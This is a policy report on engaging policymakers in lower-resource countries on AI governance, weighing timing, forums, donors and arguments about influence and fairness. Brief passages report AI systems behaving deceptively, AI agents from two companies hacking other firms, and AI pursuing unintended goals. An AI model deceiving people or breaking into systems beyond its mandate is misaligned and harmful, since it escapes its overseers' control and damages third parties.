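# Engaging policymakers in lower-resource countries on AI governance before systems become consequential

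## What early engagement is, and which countries it concerns

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and working habits through which societies try to steer how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Early engagement means working on it with a country's decision-makers before advanced AI forces them to make major choices. Those decision-makers may be ministers, regulators, members of parliament, diplomats, or civil servants who will later have to approve contracts. The people who engage them may come from a UN agency, a foreign aid ministry, a charity or a local university. The idea mainly concerns poorer countries, which will not build the most capable systems but will be affected by them. People disagree about whether it is a good use of money.

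Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of governance as one. Development-side governance is meant to change how companies build AI systems. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, make most of the relevant decisions. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, lists these as what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Deployment-side governance covers the rules and preparations that affect how people use AI inside a country and how well the country withstands misuse. Examples include a purchasing rule for the health ministry and a police unit that can investigate fraud committed with cloned voices. Any government can try deployment-side measures at home, but it is much less clear whether a poor country's government can also have a say over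 a training run in California.

### Three senses of "early"

"Early" needs a reference point, and people who urge early engagement have at least three in mind, often without saying which.

Some people define "early" as before frontier systems have dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. AI Safety Connect, a group that brings officials, companies and researchers together, is concerned with this threshold. Its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, told a session in New Delhi in February 2026 that safety was not keeping pace with the technology, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). By this measure, much of the time has passed. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI published its first report, and the UN (2026) warned when announcing it that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth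 in capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and that science cannot at present guarantee that more capable ones will not cause catastrophic harm.

The lack of a safety guarantee does not show that a system is dangerous, and "dangerous capabilities" arrive one at a time rather than on a single date. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026, cybersecurity worries following the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, were also starting to change political thinking about limits on uncontrollable AI. In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) described leading researchers and technology executives disagreeing in public over whether to slow development. If early engagement is timed by dangerous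 capabilities, the time left is the time before the next one arrives.

Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, instead measured "early" against deployment. At the New Delhi session, Kim argued that developing countries need capacity and partners early, so that they can design safety into AI systems before deploying them on a large scale. Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of working-age people who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft (2026) put it at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. The second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, with 18.8% worldwide, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). So roughly one working-age person in six in the Global South already uses these tools. The gap between North and South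 grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points over the quarter, although both shares rose by about 5% in relative terms.

Countries vary widely around that average. South Africa stood at 23.1% in the first quarter, according to the South African outlet IT-Online, well above the world figure of 17.8%. Thailand had reached 13.4% by the second quarter, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier edition in the series, put some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia below 10%, so wide use there is still to come. It also found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access.

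These estimates come from a company that sells AI, and they count only people who use generative products. They omit systems such as a bank's credit-scoring model or a welfare office's fraud detector, which can change the lives of people who have never used a chatbot. The estimates may therefore understate how much AI already affects people in countries with low personal use.

The last deadline is the point at which international rules settle, and it is the furthest off. Chesterman calls the international response so far fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". The UN process is only now moving from broad discussion towards what the Center on International Cooperation describes as common understandings on priority areas, still a long way from a treaty. But rules can settle without a treaty. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point to the "Brussels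 Effect", the spread of European Union standards to countries that had no part in writing them, and to the de facto standards that large technology companies set through their products. A government that waits for a formal negotiation may find that its suppliers and trading partners have already set most of the rules.

Engagement can still come early, but only relative to a particular decision in a particular country. It can come before a ministry signs a long contract for a system it cannot inspect, before diplomats go to the next UN meeting, or before a parliament votes on an AI bill. Okolo and Raji describe such bills that were pending in Nigeria and Kenya when they wrote.

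Acting at that stage has a drawback. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980, and Chesterman restates it for AI as a choice between acting early, when action is easy but too little is known about the risks, and waiting, which makes the risks clearer but harder to address. The UN announcement raises the same concern, that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. These arguments do not establish whether it is worse for a government to act too early or too late.

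### Lower-resource countries and middle powers

In this report, a lower-resource country is a low- or middle-income country with little money, computing power or specialist staff for AI, and no clear route to building frontier systems. The shortages extend to basic infrastructure such as internet access. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. They also cite a projection that the cost of training a leading model would reach a billion dollars by 2027.

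Malawi is a clear case. It is among the world's poorest countries, AI works less well in its main languages than in English, and it does not appear on Okolo and Raji's list of the thirteen African countries that had a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. (A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and plans; it is usually not a law.)

A middle power is a country that has regional or international influence but is not a superpower. South Korea is a rich middle power. It hosted one of the international AI summits, belongs to the network of government institutes that test advanced AI, and has a diplomat co-chairing the next UN dialogue. About 40% of its working-age population uses generative AI.

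Speakers at international meetings often mention the two groups together. At the New Delhi session Eileen Donahoe, a former US diplomat, argued that middle-power and "global-majority" states could shape AI safety through pooled resources, market influence and new kinds of regulation. South Korea has market influence, but Malawi has very little on its own, so an argument that works for South Korea may not work for Malawi. Some countries fall between the two groups, India above all. It has great diplomatic weight and, as Okolo and Raji observe, growing AI capabilities, but also hundreds of millions of poor people.

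Two wider labels, "Global South" and the newer "Global Majority", will appear often. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", by which they mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose people others have classed as racial minorities. The labels overlap, and neither is equivalent to "lower-resource countries", because both include India as well as Malawi.

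### What engagement consists of, and who pays

Most of the practical work is called capacity building, which covers training, advice, staff and institutions meant to help a government make and carry out policy.

The most familiar form of early engagement is training officials. In June 2026 the Kofi Annan International Peacekeeping Training Centre in Ghana and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a Japanese-funded project on AI and cybersecurity governance for the fifteen states on the African Union's Peace and Security Council. The project combines research, policy dialogue and training, and the centre expects it to support new courses, according to UNDP's *Securing Ghana's Digital Future* (2026). It officially runs for only a year, from March 2026 to March 2027, and about nine months remained at the launch. Donors tend to bring their own frameworks as well as money, and at the launch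 Japan's representative recalled the Hiroshima AI Process, the international talks that Japan started through the G7 in 2023.

Helping to draft a national strategy involves outsiders more closely in a government's own affairs. Kenya began work on its strategy in 2024 with German and European Union support and published it in March 2025. Much of the German help came through GIZ, a development agency that the German government funds.

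In theory, a readiness assessment comes earlier in the process. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a standard method for assessing a country's laws, skills, infrastructure and institutions before anyone recommends a policy. The European Commission and Japan are among those that have paid for governments to go through it.

Other funders support people outside government. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry, for example, finance the AI for Development programme, which supports research groups in Africa and elsewhere. The funders hope that ministers will eventually be able to get advice from researchers nearby.

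Another form of early engagement is helping policymakers join international discussions and contribute usefully to them. AI Safety Connect holds meetings alongside the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, runs some capacity building, and says that one of its founding purposes is to involve the global majority in frontier AI safety. Its funding in New Delhi came from private sponsors, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, and Donahoe, whose investment firm was another sponsor, both spoke on the panel. This is common at such events, but it means that funders helped shape the discussion.

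In all of these examples, much or all of the money comes from outside the country meant to benefit. Foreign money can pay for work that a finance ministry would not fund. It can also stop when a donor's government changes, or steer officials towards the subjects the donor cares about.

### The forums

Four sets of meetings and institutions come up constantly in arguments about who has a voice.

The AI summits bring together governments and companies, and produce declarations rather than binding law. The first was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. The summits have changed in character over time. Chesterman recalls that the 2025 meeting in Paris replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show.

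The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in 2024, has also changed its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members compare methods for testing AI systems, and they completed their first joint guidance around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists ten members, of which Kenya is the only African one: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

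The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to build a shared body of evidence. The General Assembly appointed its forty members in February 2026 for three years, and they serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists members from Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, among other countries. The panel assesses research and writes reports but has no power to make rules.

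It presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting open to every member state. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary, in the version on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, records emerging agreement that countries need capacity and not only access to AI. Agreement may have been possible because the point is hard to dispute. The second meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

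### Four positions

People who favour engaging early think that officials who already understand AI and know whom to call will make better choices during a policy window, when an event or political change briefly makes a new policy possible. Others would put the effort elsewhere, because a few companies and governments make the most important decisions and few people are able to influence them. A more cautious group would start with small projects and long relationships, since nobody yet knows much about what works and a bad first attempt can put officials off the subject. Some would start from local priorities such as health, farming, jobs or language, and bring in frontier risks where they affect those priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* page summarises a UN panel brief which likewise holds that building frontier models is not the only route.

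These positions can overlap. A project on voice-cloning fraud in Lilongwe could satisfy three of them. They differ on whether countries without frontier AI have any influence on the people who build it and, if they have none, whether preparation at home is worthwhile by itself. They also differ on whether early groundwork lasts once trained officials change jobs and governments fall, or whether it leaves behind what development scholars call isomorphic mimicry, a strategy or agency that has the outward form of a working institution but no ability to act. Another question is who gains, since the ministry, the donor, the consultant and the citizen may each get something quite different from the same workshop.

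## The case for engaging early

People favour early engagement for several reasons. Some want to protect people in poorer countries from harm that AI could cause. Others worry about what happens to an international agreement that most of the world had no part in writing. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject another, so it helps to know what each assumes and what evidence would refute it.

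### What poorer countries could lose

The most detailed account of the dangers is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a December 2024 paper by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues for the Canadian think tank CIGI. They define highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They expected such systems within five to ten years, and argue that the damage would be worse in countries with weak institutions, recurring armed conflict or economies built on cheap labour. They describe six harms: economic decline, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death caused by AI that nobody can control.

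The economic harm would start with work that people do online. Companies in rich countries have moved much of their telemarketing and IT support to places where wages are lower. A company might pay $25 an hour for a call-centre worker at home and $8 for one abroad (the figures are invented). If software can do the same job for $2 an hour, the company no longer gains from the lower wage abroad and can bring the work home and automate it. Abungu and colleagues expect robots to have a similar effect on factory work later. A country that relies on selling cheap labour would then earn less from exports, and its remaining exports would buy fewer imports.

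Abungu and colleagues then point to weaker economies and greater dependence on rich states. They do not spell out the effect on public finances, but it is easy to infer. A call centre that earns $10 million a year from foreign clients might pay $7 million in wages. If the government collects a fifth of those wages, through income tax and taxes on what the workers buy, it loses $1.4 million a year when the centre closes. The country also has less foreign currency coming in to pay its dollar debts. Meanwhile, the laid-off workers need help, and the government has to fund any AI regulator from the same shrinking budget.

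Several steps in this chain might not happen. Software may help call-centre workers abroad do more instead of replacing them, or cheaper service may increase demand enough to sustain employment. Some countries also have little of this work to lose. The Philippines, with its large call-centre industry, is much more exposed than Malawi, whose main export is tobacco. Malawi could instead lose the chance to grow as other poor countries did, through cheap labour and exports.

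Abungu and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war, because the attacker risks fewer soldiers, and that they let small groups mount large attacks. Armies and rebels in poor countries would not have to build these weapons themselves. Foreign backers already send drones to warring sides, as critics accuse Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of doing in Sudan. The prices of such weapons also tend to fall.

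AI agents could also help dictators, who now need people to watch their critics. Agents could do this work around the clock and would be less likely than soldiers to disobey an order out of conscience. Many Global South countries have weak courts, and many either lack data-protection laws or struggle to enforce them. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that governments already use AI to monitor journalists and politicians in countries including Uganda and Zimbabwe.

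The argument that people in lower-resource countries are more vulnerable to manipulation by AI has less evidence behind it. Surveys do find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries, and a chatbot that knows its user well might exploit that trust. But the claim that lower levels of schooling would also make people easier to manipulate relies on research about belief in false scientific claims, which is a different problem.

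The cultural harm would come from the way companies train their models. The training text over-represents some parts of the world, and companies then adjust the model using human ratings, which reflect the raters' values. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that attributes a shift towards more secular answers between two OpenAI models to this adjustment. Mass death would come from systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Abungu and colleagues think it would be especially unjust for people to die from a technology that mainly benefits others, but this danger threatens people in richer countries just as much.

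They doubt that domestic rules would achieve much against this. People can get round a ban on software with a virtual private network, the computers that run it may be in another country, and regulators lack money and specialists. At the time of writing, they knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments while the systems are still in development.

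This reasoning has a gap, because a country may have a great deal to lose and still have no means of changing what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco. Abungu, Malonza and Adan have set out possible routes to influence in separate work, but exposure to a harm is not one of them. The doubts about domestic rules apply mainly to software that people reach over the internet. A government can decide whether its police buy a face-recognition system without having to block a website. The argument from exposure fails for any harm a country cannot reduce at home or abroad, and it loses most of its urgency for a harm the country could handle equally well after it appeared.

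### Few people doing the work

If a government can reduce at least some of these harms, helping it may take unusually few resources, according to Heramb Podar of Encode India, a youth advocacy group. Podar has helped draft policy recommendations to institutions in Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia and elsewhere, and says that some of the consultations drew fewer than ten public submissions. Governments often start from an international text, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and change it only slightly. They also make mistakes that an outsider can correct, such as assuming in one policy document that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

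Podar concludes that one well-argued submission can change how a ministry sees a risk, and that its writer doesn't need millions of dollars or an office in the capital. A ministry that has received eight submissions might learn a lot from the next one, while a ministry with three hundred will probably learn little. Podar also thinks the stakes are high, because the state is the most powerful actor in many lower-resource countries, and a police department's actions or a purchasing decision can matter more than anything a company does.

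But a small number of submissions is weak evidence that submissions influence policy. A ministry may receive only eight because nobody noticed the consultation, or because local groups have learnt that officials do not read submissions. To find out whether submissions had an effect, someone would have to compare the policy before and after the consultation and ask officials why they made any changes. Podar writes from experience of the work and offers no such comparison.

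Local groups may also be more common than they appear from abroad. CIPESA, a digital-rights organisation for eastern and southern Africa, makes submissions on national AI strategies and has analysed AI governance in 14 African countries. The Global Center on AI Governance has contributed to AI strategies and technical advisory bodies. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, written by a Brazilian in 2026, maps the region's research, training and government preparation. The same year, an organiser building a group called AI Safety Nigeria published *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*. After readers replied with examples of African projects, the organiser agreed that the field was "more alive than it appears from the outside" and that the problem was its low visibility.

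There may still be too little work on frontier AI in particular, or too few groups that foreign funders have heard of. In that case, the neglect argument supports paying people who already know the ministry much more than it supports sending newcomers. If ministries ignored what they received, the argument would support neither.

### Talking while the stakes are low

Podar's argument applies once a ministry is writing a policy. An older one favours talking to officials before there is anything to write.

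In June 2023, Renan Araujo recalled the case for engaging early in a post on building the field of AI safety in low- and middle-income countries. The post was part of *EA Strategy Fortnight*, a series on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Araujo, who comes from Brazil and had worked on a talent search among Brazilian students, was describing the period before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the crypto exchange FTX, a large funder of the movement, collapsed. Money for experiments had been easy to get. Most poorer countries had no obvious part in developing advanced AI, so a clumsy conversation about it seemed unlikely to do much damage. Talking might turn up talented people and prepare decision-makers for "more consequential times".

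Priming takes little effort, but it works only if officials remember what they learnt, or at least whom to ask, and some of them are still in a relevant job when a decision has to be made. What they learnt also has to fit that decision, which is hard to arrange when the technology changes so fast. An official who studied chatbots in 2022 may have to make decisions in 2027 about software agents that sign contracts.

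The theory of policy windows, developed by the American political scientist John Kingdon, suggests why the preparation might still be useful. Kingdon thought that a policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. People who start writing a proposal only when that happens are usually too late to use the opening. *New Global Governance Window*, by Wiaterek, applies the theory to AI and urges Global South countries to seize the present "AI moment" to secure seats in global governance. This fits awkwardly with priming, because if the window is already open, officials need a finished proposal more than an introduction to the subject.

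Araujo described priming as something that had seemed worth trying, with no evidence that it had worked, and by mid-2023 was advising newcomers to begin with modest educational projects. Priming was also attractive because it took little effort, which is largely no longer true now that companies, donors and foreign governments all want ministers' attention on AI. It may still take little effort on narrower subjects where nobody is lobbying yet. The argument would fail if trained officials forgot the material or left their posts before they needed it, or if officials with no preparation learnt just as well once a crisis had begun. Supporters of training seldom mention the last possibility.

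Whether priming helps the country depends on who chooses the subject. Araujo was thinking about worldwide danger from advanced AI, and an official who has learnt about that may be no better at buying software for a hospital.

### Winning consent for later rules

Sumaya Nur Adan argues in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that rich countries have reasons of their own to involve poorer ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, published the post shortly before the first AI summit in November 2023.

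Adan observes that AI capabilities spread. As development gets cheaper, knowledge spreads, and useful data and software become free online, many countries will probably gain what only a few have now. Some dangers can come from a single careless country. For example, if one government fails to stop the publication of a tool that helps people design biological weapons, people anywhere can use it, and Adan notes that such tools need comparatively little computing power. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, draw a parallel with food. In 2008 Chinese producers sold milk and infant formula containing melamine, a toxic chemical, which harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. On this view, an agreement among today's AI powers will probably fail unless more countries join.

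Adan then argues that including countries early makes a coalition easier to expand. States that took part from the start and felt valued are more likely to stay committed. They can also object to wording that would put others off later. For example, a first agreement that focuses on stopping the spread of AI technology may look to a poor country like an agreement to keep it poor. Adan adds that rich states would otherwise miss useful expertise, some of it from countries whose workers label AI training data. She also warns that neglected countries might drift towards a rival coalition, perhaps around China. This matters more to the United States than to a country like Kenya, which may get better terms if two blocs want its support and it commits to neither.

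Adan argues that exclusion is risky, citing two treaties that "seemingly faltered" because they caused mistrust among the countries left out, but the record only partly supports her.

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment would have given companies strong legal protection when they invested abroad. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began negotiating it in 1995. Negotiating in a small forum made economic sense, because the OECD's 29 members accounted for about 90% of the world's stock of foreign direct investment, as the G8 Research Group pointed out. Governments suspended the talks in April 1998, France withdrew in October, and the OECD announced their end on 3 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*.

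*Lessons from the MAI* (1999), by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, traces the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment mainly to events inside the rich countries. Members disagreed about what counted as an investment, about special treatment for culture, and about whether companies could take governments to arbitration. Campaigners circulated the draft over the internet and attacked it. Businesses lost interest when they saw that the agreement would leave out most tax matters and open few new markets. New centre-left governments had other priorities. Neumayer's *Multilateral agreement on investment* (1999) also points to internal disagreements and opposition from parts of civil society.

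Exclusion did play a part. UNCTAD describes developing countries' lack of direct input as "an added difficulty", and European Voice (1998) reported that the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, called for new talks with "all the players, notably developing countries". But Jospin also objected that the draft placed private interests above state sovereignty, and the OECD had let eight non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, take part as observers. The best support for Adan is a calculation that UNCTAD mentions only briefly. Rich countries were already largely open to one another's investors, so some people thought the real gain would come when developing countries joined. Governments could not be sure that many would, which gave them less reason to fight for the agreement.

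The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which aimed to tighten enforcement of intellectual-property rights across borders, met with mistrust from China and India. Geist's *WTO Report on TRIPS Council and ACTA* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the two countries told the World Trade Organization's council on intellectual property that agreements like ACTA could distort trade and weaken the flexibility in existing rules, for instance on public health. That autumn India complained that ACTA "completely bypasses" the established multilateral processes, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *TRIPS Council Discusses Efficacy of ACTA Public Health Amendment* (2010).

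Yet the European Parliament stopped ACTA from becoming law in the EU, rejecting it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions (European Parliament, 2012). The member responsible for the file thought the text was too vague and feared for citizens' liberties. Thousands of Europeans had lobbied against the treaty, and 2.8 million people worldwide had signed a petition. Dür and Mateo (2014) trace the result to a campaign that a few citizen groups started with little money. Mexico and Morocco had helped negotiate ACTA, so it was not purely a rich countries' project.

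The outsiders' complaint and the European vote were connected. India told the WTO that 633 members of the European Parliament had backed a resolution deploring the way ACTA bypassed existing organisations (Geist, 2010, *India at WTO over ACTA*). The Parliament's Development Committee was one of five that gave a negative opinion before the vote (Jasserand, 2012, *European Parliament*). Oxfam argued that the treaty could have made medicines much more expensive for the world's poorest people (DW, *ACTA axed by EU parliament*). The outsiders' exclusion gave European opponents another argument, but their worries about liberties at home seem to have mattered more.

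Both treaties also failed too soon to test Adan's main claim, because neither reached the point where rich countries were applying it and needed poorer ones to join. The global minimum tax on companies, which Adan mentions, did spread from a small group, growing from talks within the OECD and the G20 to more than 130 countries. That looks like a case of late consent, although the G20 includes Brazil, India and South Africa.

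Including countries does not guarantee their consent, either. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement concentrates on transparency and simpler administration, and leaves out the most contentious subjects of the 1990s, such as investors' right to bring claims against states. It had the backing of 131 WTO members, including most developing countries (94 of them). *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (Sauvant and Aggarwal, 2026) recounts how India alone vetoed it at a ministerial conference in March 2026, after South Africa and Türkiye had withdrawn their objections. Sauvant had jointly led the UNCTAD team that produced the 1999 study, which recommended modest aims and wide involvement from the beginning, and the new agreement fits that advice.

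Podar and colleagues cite the UN's 2018 migration compact as a warning about legitimacy. This example has a similar drawback, because the process was open to all UN members and the governments that withdrew included the United States and several in Europe.

Early inclusion may well make later agreement more likely, but these cases do not show by how much. Adan's argument would fail if a few states could keep dangerous capabilities to themselves indefinitely, or if latecomers joined as readily as founders.

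### The right to a say

Some people think poorer countries should have a place in AI governance even if including them doesn't improve the rules. Alongside her practical arguments, Adan argues that it is wrong to leave most countries out of decisions about AI products when companies in a few countries release them and they affect people everywhere. Podar and colleagues quote the slogan "nothing about us without us" and put the Global South's share of the world's population at 88%.

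In The New Times, a senior attorney at Rwanda's justice ministry asks who "we" are when experts discuss what "we" must do about AI. The attorney imagines a West African family applying for a loan to pay for a funeral. A credit system trained on Western financial habits may treat the expense as irresponsible and refuse the loan. The attorney also notes that *gukora*, an ordinary Kinyarwanda word for working, was a euphemism for killing during the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. An AI system without that history might misinterpret a witness in the trials that followed. Both examples involve missing knowledge as well as unfairness, so they also support Adan's point about expertise.

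On paper, the countries left out have gained a good deal since 2023, when Adan pointed to the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as places where rich countries talked mostly among themselves. The UN dialogue is now open to every member state, and *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (Sidgel, 2026) describes how campaigners from poorer countries attend as well, including the head of Digital Rights Nepal. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre praises India's AI summit, the first in the Global South, for putting developing countries' concerns at the centre of the agenda, though as an organisation of developing countries it has an interest in saying so. In a submission before the Geneva meeting, however, the Tech Global Institute argued that the Global North's rules and priorities still dominated the debate, according to CADE's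 *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*.

The fairness argument does not depend on results, so proof that a country has little influence would not defeat it. A more serious objection is that including a government in discussions may not give its citizens any influence over them. Abungu and colleagues warn that some of these governments could use AI to spy on their opponents. Officials of such a government are unlikely to represent the people it spies on. Fairness to those people might mean supporting journalists, courts and local campaigners, sometimes against the government's wishes.

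### What has to happen early

Many of these arguments would justify engagement at any time, but priming has no value after the decision has been made. The urgency of the other arguments depends on how hard it would be to act later.

Draft agreements are easier to change than signed treaties. Intellectual Property Watch reported that by October 2010, some of the ACTA provisions that had most worried outsiders, including the treatment of patents in border measures, had disappeared from the text. The timing does not prove that the June protests caused these changes, but governments could make them without reopening a signed agreement. This is a reason to consult countries early, whether the aim is to win their consent or to treat them fairly.

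Late action can also work, but people may be harmed before it comes. Podar and colleagues recall that in the 1980s and 1990s rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker laws, and that the crisis led to the Basel Convention, a treaty to control the trade. The treaty came too late to spare the communities that had already received the waste. With AI, the case for preparing early is strongest where preparation takes years. Building a court that can enforce a privacy law takes that long, while a hospital can tighten its rules for buying software much faster.

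The neglect of this work is a reason to hurry only if other advisers are about to arrive or a consultation is about to close. The Rwandan attorney argues for urgency on different grounds, calling it dangerous for poorer countries to wait until they are "ready", because AI tools already influence decisions in their schools, clinics and banks. This is a good reason to act soon, but it assumes that AI systems are already consequential there.

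The arguments can also favor different uses of a small government's staff. Suppose a ministry has two people who understand AI. Adan's argument is a reason to send them to Geneva, where their agreement might one day help sustain a global regime. Exposure to harm at home is more often a reason to keep them in the capital, working on the data-protection law or reading the contract for the police cameras. A foreign funder whose main concern is global risk may pay for their travel but not for their work at home.

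## The case for putting the effort elsewhere

A charity that wants advanced AI to go well could pay for an adviser in Lilongwe, Malawi, or in Washington, where officials can stop an AI company from selling a model abroad. One argument for Washington is that a few governments and companies decide how to build frontier AI, so scarce people and money belong close to them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws a different conclusion from similar facts. In his January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that AI safety advocates outside the two AI powers should help their own governments cope with what American companies build instead of trying to change it.

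### The few who decide

In 2026 the US government showed how much it can do alone. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* recounts that Washington intervened when Anthropic planned to let more organisations use Claude Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Soon afterwards, in a dispute with the company, Washington used export controls that cut off worldwide access to another model, Claude Fable 5. No other government outside China has comparable power over a leading developer. A funder with ten specialists might reasonably want all ten near the people who make such decisions.

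Adan, who favours including poorer countries, explains why rich governments have preferred to talk among themselves. A small group of similar countries can agree more quickly. Two governments have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the UN have 18,528. Rich governments may also think that most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies, so an agreement among them would remove most of it, at least for now. Other countries may then adopt the rules later, as many did with ideas from the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

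A small forum speeds up agreement only if its members want one, and the US government currently doesn't. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that Washington also planned to press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The US does lead a small group of its own, Pax Silica, but at the group's summit in June the American official Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). If the leading country writes no safety rules, other countries have none to copy.

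The concentration of risk is a better reason for putting the effort elsewhere, and recent diplomacy is consistent with it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what it calls the two countries' first AI dialogue, held while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), but a framework without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

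These reasons mainly concern whom to invite to a negotiation. A funder who accepts them still has to ask whether one more adviser in Washington would change anything, given how many lobbyists, researchers and officials already work there. The reasons also leave out how to govern the use of AI once it is deployed. A bank in Kathmandu would not learn from an agreement between Washington and Beijing on testing models how to check that a caller is really its customer. Adan herself sees a place for talks among rich countries or great powers, so long as they don't replace wider ones.

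### Outside pressure on American companies

Leicht's argument concerns middle powers, which he defines in *The Awareness Gap* as advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI, roughly the G20 without the United States and China. Malawi and Nepal are far outside that group, and each part of his case changes when applied to them.

Leicht begins by claiming that outsiders can no longer influence American AI development. The most serious attempt is the EU's AI Act. In theory, a company that wants European customers has to meet European conditions, and since a separate model for Europe would cost too much, it changes the model for everyone. Leicht thinks this works best the first time, while officials can settle the details without much political attention. By 2026 AI was a major political subject, and a company that found a European rule too burdensome could ask the US government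 to fight it. He grants that the Act's code of practice is an effective way to implement its safety rules, but doubts that it gained enough over SB-53, a Californian AI law, to justify the effort.

He thinks even less of international campaigns. He says that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of the call at the UN for "red lines" that AI must not cross. He has more respect for a paper by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, because it is honest about what real pressure would take. As he describes it, middle powers would have to threaten a former ally with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. Any one of them could then gain a great deal by abandoning the others, so he considers it impossible to win support for the plan.

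The European part of this argument is now being tested. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first attempt to apply the Act's rules to leading developers. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies, and the EU's AI Office was investigating, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the case (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In early December officials were still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Leicht will have been too pessimistic if the companies pay a large fine or change how they contain their agents, and right if the case fades under American pressure.

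Malawi could not use large fines to test whether outside pressure changes how AI companies behave. Suppose a company sells $30 billion of AI services a year worldwide and $3 million in Malawi (both figures are invented). A fine of 3% of worldwide sales would be $900 million, or 300 years of the company's revenue in Malawi, so the company would leave. Nepal is in much the same position. The claim that outside pressure fails is therefore more convincing for a poor country acting alone than for the EU, although small states have sometimes done better by acting together.

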